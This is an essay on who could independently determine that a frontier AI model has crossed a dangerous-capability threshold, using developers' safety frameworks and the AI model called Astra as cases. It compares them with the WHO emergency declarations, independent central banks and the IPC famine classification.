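# Who could independently determine that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

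## Who decides today whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold?

AI developers test their strongest models for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. A capability threshold is a stated level of such ability at which a developer or a law requires further measures, usually stronger safeguards. Most thresholds come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models) set their thresholds and say what they will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on these documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research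 centre GovAI.

A threshold has no effect until someone finds that a model has crossed it. A determination is a formal finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, and the determining body is whoever has the authority to make that finding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each the determining body for their own models.

### Three thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) includes a threshold for automated research and development. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and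 also at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before such help arrived. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81.

OpenAI has two grades of threshold, High and Critical. Under the wording in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has promised to revise its framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts abilities into High and Critical.

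Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level when it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

No test score settles any of these questions. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many", how much help is enough, and what is plausible, so the less the tests settle, the more the result depends on who interprets them. Anthropic relied on tests fixed in advance until October 2024, when it began asking its staff to argue instead that a model was still far enough from the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that it had become harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so required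 assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

### From test results to a signature

Anthropic makes this decision through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, using evidence that includes capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate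 body in Anthropic's governance structure, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic is required to commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed, so a finding of "not crossed" also removes the duty to have anyone outside examine that finding. However, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive a report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may disagree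 in public, but they cannot overturn the decision. An outside evaluator challenged Anthropic's reading of this threshold in 2026.

OpenAI gives the central role to its Safety Advisory Group, which the *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of company leaders. The group reviews whether safeguards are strong enough and can recommend approval, more testing or better protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group's advice goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions".

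In a matter of weeks, OpenAI itself decided that its model Astra had crossed a capability threshold, though outsiders supplied evidence about the model. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, the company announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It named nobody who had taken part in the decision. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first of the company's models to reach the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, with stronger protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI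 Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, and by Apollo Research, a non-governmental evaluator.

Google DeepMind explains how it tests models in more detail than who makes the decisions. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, and they set an alert threshold somewhat below that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses how close it is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts "as needed". If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. If a model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" must accept the safety case before any external release, but Google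 DeepMind does not identify that function in its account of the process. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed other parts of the update but called the new governance section thin and noted the continued reliance on internal judgment.

### Four tasks inside one decision

Discussions of who should "decide" often conflate four jobs: setting the threshold, measuring the model, determining whether it has crossed the threshold, and ordering the response. OpenAI did all four in Astra's case, at least until outside testers joined in the measuring. Each job could instead go to a different body, and a body well suited to one could be badly suited to the rest.

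Whoever sets a threshold can change whether it has been crossed without any new evidence. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That reading is defensible, but an outside body with authority to decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and none over its wording, would have had to answer a different question in July than in June.

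Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold also involves deciding how much doubt justifies action, which measurement cannot settle. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI ran more tests on Astra and changed its finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Although the earlier measurements were preliminary, the first finding was already enough to bring in tighter security, because somebody had chosen to treat serious doubt as a reason to act.

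A finding that a model has crossed a threshold does not automatically determine the company's response. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Google DeepMind may consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. A company can also act without any new finding. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve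 safety*.

### What would make a decider independent

A body outside a company can still depend on it. To judge its independence, we can ask who appoints the decision-makers, who pays them, who controls their information, and who can dismiss them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are company insiders who do this work as part of their jobs, so they lack independence on the first count and probably on all four. They may still be honest and brave, but independence concerns what happens to people when they give an unwelcome answer, and an employee's livelihood depends on the company that receives it.

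Anthropic selects its external reviewers, with the Trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy also warns against teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but it leaves to judgment whether a reviewer could earn, say, half its income from them. It sets no term of office, so a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company.

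The reviewers' main weakness is limited information. Anthropic promises them a nearly complete version of its own report and some time for follow-up questions, but not access to the model. They can find gaps in the company's reasoning but will struggle to identify tests it never ran.

### Why it matters who decides

Two errors are possible. A false alarm, which is a finding that a model crossed the threshold when it did not, causes delay and unnecessary restrictions. A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed crossing, and p the probability, given the available evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold.

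Declaring a crossing risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Staying silent risks a missed crossing, at an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is the cheaper course when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which works out as

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9. The cut-off is then 0.10, so society should want a declaration whenever the probability of a crossing is above 10%, even if the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

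Now suppose the developer decides. It bears the whole loss from a false alarm, in sales and in ground lost to competitors, but only a third of the damage from a missed crossing, because most of the victims of a large cyberattack or an epidemic are other people. It therefore declares a crossing only if the probability is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the evidence puts the probability at 0.20, society's expected loss is 1.8 if the developer stays silent and 0.8 if it declares. The developer's own expected losses are 0.6 and 0.8, so it stays silent. This conflict arises even though both sides agree on what the test results show and nobody has lied, so better tests would not necessarily resolve it.

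| Decider | Cost of false alarm to decider | Cost of missed crossing to decider | Cut-off | Finding at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | Crossed |
| Developer | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | Not crossed |
| Official who fears blame | 1/3 | 9 | about 0.04 | Crossed |

The public official in the last row would take all the blame for a disaster but feel only a third of the losses from delay. That official would declare a crossing at a probability of 0.05, when society would be better off waiting. The cut-off depends on the ratio between the two losses as the decider feels them, so a body with only a tiny stake in both errors would choose society's cut-off if its stakes were in the same proportion as society's.

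These numbers are invented, and real costs are far harder to pin down. The direction of the bias still tells an observer how to read a developer's findings. If a company with a cut-off of 0.25 declares a crossing, society would have declared one too. If it declares that there was no crossing, the probability could be 0.01 or 0.24, and an outsider cannot tell which. The negative findings are the ones that most need a second opinion. (The inference weakens if a company gains something from declaring, since "too dangerous to release freely" is also a kind of advertisement.)

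### The developers' case for deciding themselves

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their models better than anyone else does. This argument is strongest for automated research. Google DeepMind points out that no outside group is likely to put more effort into AI research with its models than it does, so it uses records of its own progress as evidence. Anthropic's threshold depends on similar facts about how fast the company's research is progressing, which an outsider would have to ask for.

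The argument is weaker for misuse because, as Google DeepMind notes, attackers may try much harder to bring out a model's dangerous abilities than the company does when it assesses them. Developers do not always do elicitation well, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the model to be low.

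Another argument for leaving the central judgment to developers is that they hold the model, run its safeguards and answer for the consequences, while an outside body would do none of these. The cut-off formula gives this argument some support. Strict liability would raise the developer's share of M, and a developer that bore all of M would use society's cut-off of 0.10. But it is implausible that a developer would bear all of M for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

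Developers can also act faster than outside reviewers. OpenAI reached its first finding on Astra overnight and began pausing work immediately, which a reviewer with 30 days to comment could not have matched. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security rules. It also reports a wider slowdown, which OpenAI attributes both to the evidence on Astra and to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its conduct also counts against the simplest version of the worry about incentives, since it acted on a suspicion and accepted delays to its own work on Astra.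 Yet speed is a reason to let developers impose precautions on their own authority, and a much weaker reason to give them the final say when they conclude that no precautions are needed.

Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. For now, it describes external review of its own reports as an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations and procedures for such reviews.

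## How do the WHO Emergency Committee and independent central banks make their decisions?

Public health and monetary policy already have settled procedures for giving a contested judgment to someone other than the parties with most at stake, which Anthropic found missing in AI. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, consults a committee of outside experts when it declares an international emergency. Many countries have a central bank that sets interest rates without needing the government's consent. WHO has to reach a finding quickly, on poor evidence, and sometimes against the wishes of governments that stand to lose from it. A central bank has to keep a promise that politicians will later be tempted to break. A body that determines whether an AI capability threshold has been crossed would probably face both problems.

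### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give WHO's Director-General the power to declare an emergency. They define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. None of these three conditions has a numerical threshold.

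The process normally starts with the government of the country where the outbreak is happening. Its officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The Director-General then consults the government. If both think there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one and ask an Emergency Committee what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must also give its view on whether there is an emergency.

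The committee has no permanent members. The Director-General keeps a roster of experts, to which every state may have one name added. For each event, the Director-General picks members from the roster for their expertise, with some regard for geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee, but it may not ask for a postponement. The committee elects its own chair and writes a summary of its views, and the Director-General then makes "the final determination". Any recommendations that follow are not legally binding.

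WHO therefore separates the tasks that OpenAI combined in Astra's case. Member states wrote the threshold, national health services do most of the measuring, the Director-General makes the determination, and governments decide how to respond. The committee only advises the Director-General, who chooses its members and calls its meetings. The Director-General depends on governments, which elect them for five years, can re-elect them once, and supply much of WHO's money. Compulsory contributions covered less than a quarter of WHO's programme budget in 2015, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's handling of the West African epidemic. The rest came from voluntary funds.

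### Ebola in 2014

Guinea and Liberia officially identified the Ebola virus in March 2014, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed "Organizational Failings" at WHO*. On 4 June, senior WHO staff in Africa raised the idea of declaring an emergency. CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* describes a 10 June memo, obtained by the Associated Press, which warned then Director-General Margaret Chan that affected countries could see a declaration as a "hostile act" and that even convening the committee might have the same effect. Internal discussions also touched on the affected countries' economies and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. A WHO spokeswoman replied that political considerations had played no role and that the press had misread the documents.

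The committee first met on 6 and 7 August, by teleconference, as WHO announced at the time. Its members agreed unanimously that the conditions for an emergency had been met, and Chan declared one on 8 August. Countries had already reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths by 4 August, according to ReliefWeb's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international emergency* (2014). More than 11,000 people had died by the following summer.

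The committee needed two days once it was asked. The two-month delay before that occurred because the person with the power to convene it had not done so. An AI review panel that could meet only when a developer or minister invited it would have the same weakness, however independent its members were.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays". It wrote that declaring an emergency takes "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and WHO's staff, and that this had been absent in the early months. But the worry about the affected countries' economies had some basis. Nearly a quarter of WHO's member states later imposed travel bans and other measures that WHO had not called for, which harmed those countries economically and socially. Neighbours may punish a government for reporting an outbreak honestly, which gives it a reason to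 report less. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued that the bargain behind the rules had broken down in West Africa, and that states were unlikely to accept sanctions for ignoring them.

The panel also objected that the Director-General could only declare a full emergency or nothing. It recommended an intermediate level of alert, which would have let WHO warn the world earlier and with fewer political consequences.

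### COVID-19, mpox and a committee that disagreed

The lack of a middle level mattered again in January 2020. The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and they complained that the choice was restrictive and binary. China had by then confirmed 557 cases. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January and favoured a declaration, which he made the same day. By then China had confirmed 7,711 cases, almost fourteen times the figure a week earlier, and 18 other countries had 83 more.

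The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for declaring an international emergency by the Emergency Committee's first meeting. The panel was at least as critical of the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen. The declaration did little to make them act.

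In July 2022 the WHO Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, became the first to declare an emergency without the committee's backing. The emergency concerned mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. In June the committee had agreed by consensus to advise against declaring one, although some members had differing views. It met again on 21 July and could not reach a consensus. Committees do not hold binding votes, but Tedros said nine members were against and six were in favour. He declared the emergency on 23 July, when there were more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories and five deaths.

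The two sides in July 2022 were partly answering different questions. Supporters argued that the outbreak fitted the definition in the regulations. Opponents pointed out that the illness was mostly mild and concentrated among men who have sex with men, and worried that a declaration would bring stigma. Stigma is a possible effect of a declaration and has little bearing on whether the outbreak meets the definition. The same confusion could easily arise over an AI model, because an expert who thinks a pause would be a mistake has a motive to find that the model has not crossed the threshold.

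| Emergency | Committee's view | Director-General's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Unanimously in favour, 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014, two months after staff raised the idea |
| COVID-19 | Split almost evenly, 22–23 January 2020; in favour, 30 January | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox | Nine against and six in favour, 21 July 2022 | 23 July 2022 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | In favour, 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026, before the committee met |

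The WHO Emergency Committee only advises the Director-General, who can declare an emergency without its support. This protects against a hesitant committee only if the Director-General is more willing to act. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although most of the committee opposed it. He had the same legal power during the COVID-19 outbreak in January 2020 but did not act without the committee's support. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO's own leadership hesitated.

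### The new rules and their first test

Amendments to the regulations took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, adding a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for communicable diseases. To qualify, an international emergency must have spread widely, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also be overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of both, and it must require rapid international action across the whole of government. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) also includes smaller changes to how states and WHO share information. A state that lacks the data to judge an event "should" now consult WHO, where the earlier wording was "may". If a state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other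 states.

Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency. Ten years after the Ebola panel asked for an intermediate level, the Director-General had gained a higher level of alert but still had none below an emergency. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments as a whole, so the same finding may now have different legal effects in different countries.

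On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared the first new emergency under the amended rules, over an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He had consulted both countries' health ministers. Three days later, he said that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) set out recommendations on 22 May. The committee had met again by late November, when WHO (2026) updated its advice.

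Tedros acted on limited evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and notes significant uncertainty about how many people were infected. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Kampala within a day of each other. WHO inferred that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the confirmed count. It later corrected the statement because a case reported as confirmed in Kinshasa turned out to be negative. The correction did not affect the finding, which rested on several kinds of evidence.

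This resembles OpenAI's first finding on Astra, in which serious doubt was enough to justify action. The speed also depended on consent, because the regulations let the Director-General skip the initial committee meeting when the affected governments agree, as they did here. If the Congolese government had objected, as WHO feared Guinea might in 2014, Tedros would have had to wait up to 48 hours for agreement and then hear the committee's views before deciding.

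### How the law protects a central bank

Central banks get their independence from statutes and treaties. In the UK, Parliament made price stability the Bank of England's main monetary objective in 1998. The government sets the target, now 2% inflation a year, and a nine-member committee at the Bank sets the interest rate by majority vote. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The Bank has what economists call "instrument independence", the freedom to choose the interest rate, but not "goal independence", the freedom to choose the target.

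Long terms and limits on dismissal protect the people who vote. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve eight years and cannot serve again, so they have no reappointment to seek. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove one of them early, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. National governors in the euro area have similar protection. When Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a corruption investigation in 2018, the court annulled the measure the following year because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. In the United States, members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered 14-year terms, and the Federal Reserve Act allows the president to remove them only "for cause". How much protection this gives them depends on American law about dismissing agency heads.

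Turkey shows the risk of giving central bank governors weak protection from dismissal. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third two days after the governor raised the rate to 19%. The next governor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices and the war in Ukraine also pushed inflation up that year, but few other countries had inflation nearly as high.

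### Why a government would give up control of interest rates

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can be worse off for being free to do what looks best at each moment. Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, applied the idea to inflation. A simple version needs four quantities. Actual inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. If inflation turns out higher than expected, wages lag behind prices, firms hire more people and output rises. The policymaker would like output to be k above its normal level, and cares about output with weight λ compared with inflation. The policymaker's loss is then

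L = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)².

Wage contracts are already signed, so the policymaker takes πᵉ as given and picks the π that makes L smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, and therefore

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ).

Let λ = 0.5 and k = 2. If the government promises zero inflation, and everyone believes it, keeping the promise costs 0.5 × 2² = 2. Breaking it with inflation of about 0.67 points costs only about 1.33, because the surprise lifts output. Workers can work this out too, so they do not believe the promise. Expectations rise until nobody is surprised any more, which means that π equals πᵉ. Putting πᵉ = π into the formula gives

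π = λk,

which here is 1 point of inflation. Output is no higher than normal, since there was no surprise, and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3. Everyone would prefer the outcome with zero inflation and a loss of 2. But the government cannot get there by good behaviour at the last minute. If people expect 1 point and it delivers zero, output falls below normal and the loss rises to 0.5 × 3² = 4.5.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. A delegate with λ = 0.1 produces inflation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. Society's loss, still measured with its own weight of 0.5, is 0.04 + 2 = 2.04, nearly as low as with a promise that everyone believed. Delegation helps, even if the delegate has no special knowledge, because the public knows that the delegate will not be tempted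 and that the government cannot step in.

Rogoff's solution makes unexpected downturns worse. If output falls by 3 points after people have signed their contracts, a policymaker with λ = 0.5 allows 1 extra point of inflation to cushion the fall. The delegate allows only about 0.27 points, so more people lose their jobs.

AI developers face a similar temptation. A company can easily promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability when that level is years away, but the promise is harder to keep once the model exists and competitors are close behind, and the company may find reasons to revise it. Anthropic removed its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026, for reasons it explained at length and may sincerely hold. An unconditional promise to pause would be more believable if a body that the company could not overrule decided whether the model had reached the dangerous level.

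Rogoff's remedy applies less well to an AI threshold body. In the simplest model, society gains from an extremely strict central banker, because surprise inflation achieves nothing on average and society loses nothing by giving it up. But with a strict threshold body, each false alarm causes real delay. The fearful official in the earlier example, who declares a crossing at a probability of about 4% when society's cut-off is 10%, makes society worse off. An AI body should therefore have a decider who weighs false alarms and missed crossings as society does, rather than the most cautious person available.

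### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged around 8%. Independence showed no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to come with slower growth or higher unemployment.

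The result is weaker outside rich countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) examined up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. An AI statute with strong tenure protections might similarly have little effect in a country where ministers get rid of awkward officials anyway.

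Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that low inflation and independent central banks are both products of a powerful financial sector that opposes inflation and defends the bank. If so, a country cannot get low inflation just by copying another country's central bank law. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule or replace its delegate. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had never seen his colleagues tempted to push output above its normal level. In the model's terms, their k was zero, which removes the inflation bias.

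Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) answers part of Posen's objection with evidence from within one country. It uses records of meetings between presidents and Federal Reserve officials, and builds its method around Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election. Drechsel found that pressure for lower rates raised prices persistently and had no lasting effect on output. Together, the studies make it likely that protection from political pressure helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the statute provides only part of that protection. Independent central banks can still forecast badly. In 2022, inflation exceeded 9% in the United States, 10% in the euro area and 11% in Britain, and the independent central banks of all three had expected the rise to fade sooner.

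### Finding a fact and setting a policy

A central bank's rate decision is a policy choice. Committee members may agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether to raise rates, because they weigh inflation and jobs differently. Whether an AI model can break into hardened computer systems without human help is mainly a question of fact, although someone has to choose how much doubt to tolerate. In this respect the threshold decision is much closer to WHO's, and arguments for giving central bankers broad discretion do not automatically justify giving it to an AI body.

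Central banks also get feedback that a body judging AI capability thresholds would lack. The Bank of England's committee votes eight times a year and can reverse itself at the next meeting. Within a couple of years it sees whether inflation returned to target, and critics can judge it by the result. A threshold body might make only a few findings a year, and if it missed a crossing, the error might stay hidden until someone misused the model. If a correct finding led to stronger safeguards and nothing bad happened, outsiders could not tell it from a false alarm.

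Central banks also have more power over the response than WHO does. When a central bank changes its rate, borrowing costs follow, whatever ministers or commercial banks think. Governments can ignore a WHO finding. A body that determines whether an AI threshold has been crossed could be designed either way, but the WHO cases suggest that governments can ignore even a correct finding if it carries no consequences.

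### Did these bodies have easy access to evidence?

A government may withhold information about an outbreak from WHO, much as a developer may withhold test results stored on its own servers. This weakens one possible objection to both models, which is that outbreaks and inflation rates are visible to outsiders while a developer's test results are not. Under the regulations, the Director-General is to rely in particular on information from the affected state, which has the strongest reason to play an outbreak down. In 2014, Guinea's health ministry allegedly hid suspected and probable cases from WHO to reassure mining workers, according to Associated Press documents described in BuzzFeed News' *WHO*.

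WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists, but it must try to verify them with the government before acting. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but it cannot enter without the government's consent. If the government refuses, WHO's main recourse is to tell other states what it knows. Outsiders trying to detect an outbreak have one advantage over an AI evaluator, because infected people cross borders and fall ill in places the first government does not control, as the two travellers did in Kampala. A model that a company uses only internally leaves far fewer traces.

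Central banks are better placed because they can usually require commercial banks to hand over data, and national statistical offices supply much of the rest. But some of what they need, such as how far output is from its normal level, cannot be observed and has to be estimated. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Athanasios Orphanides (2001) showed that the estimates policymakers had at the time were very different from those available after years of revisions. He later attributed much of the inflation of the 1970s to such errors, arguing that officials believed there was plenty of slack in the economy when there was little.

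Famine experts work with worse data than either. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to grade hunger in five phases. An area is in famine, the worst phase, when all of the following hold:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height, or at least 15% judged by the circumference of the upper arm;
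- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a camp of 50,000 people, the last condition means ten deaths a day. When analysts think an area may have reached these levels, or cannot agree whether it has, the case can go to the Famine Review Committee. This small group of independent specialists checks whether the evidence supports the classification. It can find famine with "solid evidence" when good data exist on all three conditions. When reliable data show that an area has passed two of the thresholds, the committee may infer the third from other information and find famine with "reasonable evidence". The second label allows the committee to act on incomplete data and disclose that it has done so.

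The committee used this label for Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, in a finding that the IPC published on 22 August 2025. The evidence on food and malnutrition passed the thresholds. There were no reliable figures for deaths from hunger and disease, because the health system had largely collapsed and many deaths went unrecorded. The committee judged from the trends, and from what usually happens at such levels of malnutrition, that the death rate had also passed its threshold. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of relying on partial data and of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The IPC answered that 15% was its established threshold for arm measurements, which it had also used in other countries.

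Parties that dispute a finding often attack the rule used to measure it, so it helps to have published the rule beforehand. It also helps that the committee had previously refused to find a famine. In June 2024 it reviewed an analysis by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a monitoring service funded by the US government, which concluded that northern Gaza had possibly, or even probably, passed the famine thresholds that April. The committee did not endorse this conclusion because the evidence was too uncertain.

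Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before the publication of a report on the country, but the committee still found famine in five areas. A more recent IPC alert on Sudan shows that one famine threshold can be crossed before the others. *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*, in which the aid organisation International Rescue Committee summarises the alert, reports that child malnutrition was above the famine level in two camps in South Darfur, and that child deaths had reached emergency levels. The alert warned of a growing risk of famine.

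That kind of warning is the intermediate level that WHO lacks. The IPC can say that an area is at risk of famine in a plausible worst case, and can withdraw the warning without admitting a false alarm. It had placed displaced people around Baidoa, in Somalia, in this category, and IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported in November that the risk was receding. Such warnings matter because the thresholds for a full famine classification count deaths that have already happened. About half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in Somalia's food crisis of 2010 to 2012 died before the UN declared a famine in July 2011. AI thresholds, by contrast, are meant to measure what a model could do before anyone has used it to do harm.

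### What each body had to work with

| Body | Mandate | Information | Staff | Power to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Director-General, with the Emergency Committee | Regulations binding on almost all states | Mostly from governments, which must report but may hold back | WHO's permanent staff, plus experts chosen for each event | Duty to send all states the finding, the evidence and the committee's views |
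| Independent central bank | A statute or treaty with a stated goal | Legal power to demand data from banks, plus official statistics | Hundreds of economists in the largest banks | Regular announcements, forecasts and, in many countries, published votes |
| Famine Review Committee | Rules agreed by the IPC's partner organisations | Whatever surveys and screening aid workers can manage | A handful of specialists, relying on analysts in each country | Published findings that set out the gaps in the data |

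Staff and money made a visible difference at WHO. In 2015 the Ebola panel found that WHO had no core funds for emergency response and called for a contingency fund. By 20 May 2026, three days after declaring the new Ebola emergency, Tedros had approved 3.9 million dollars from such a fund, and WHO already had a team on the ground.

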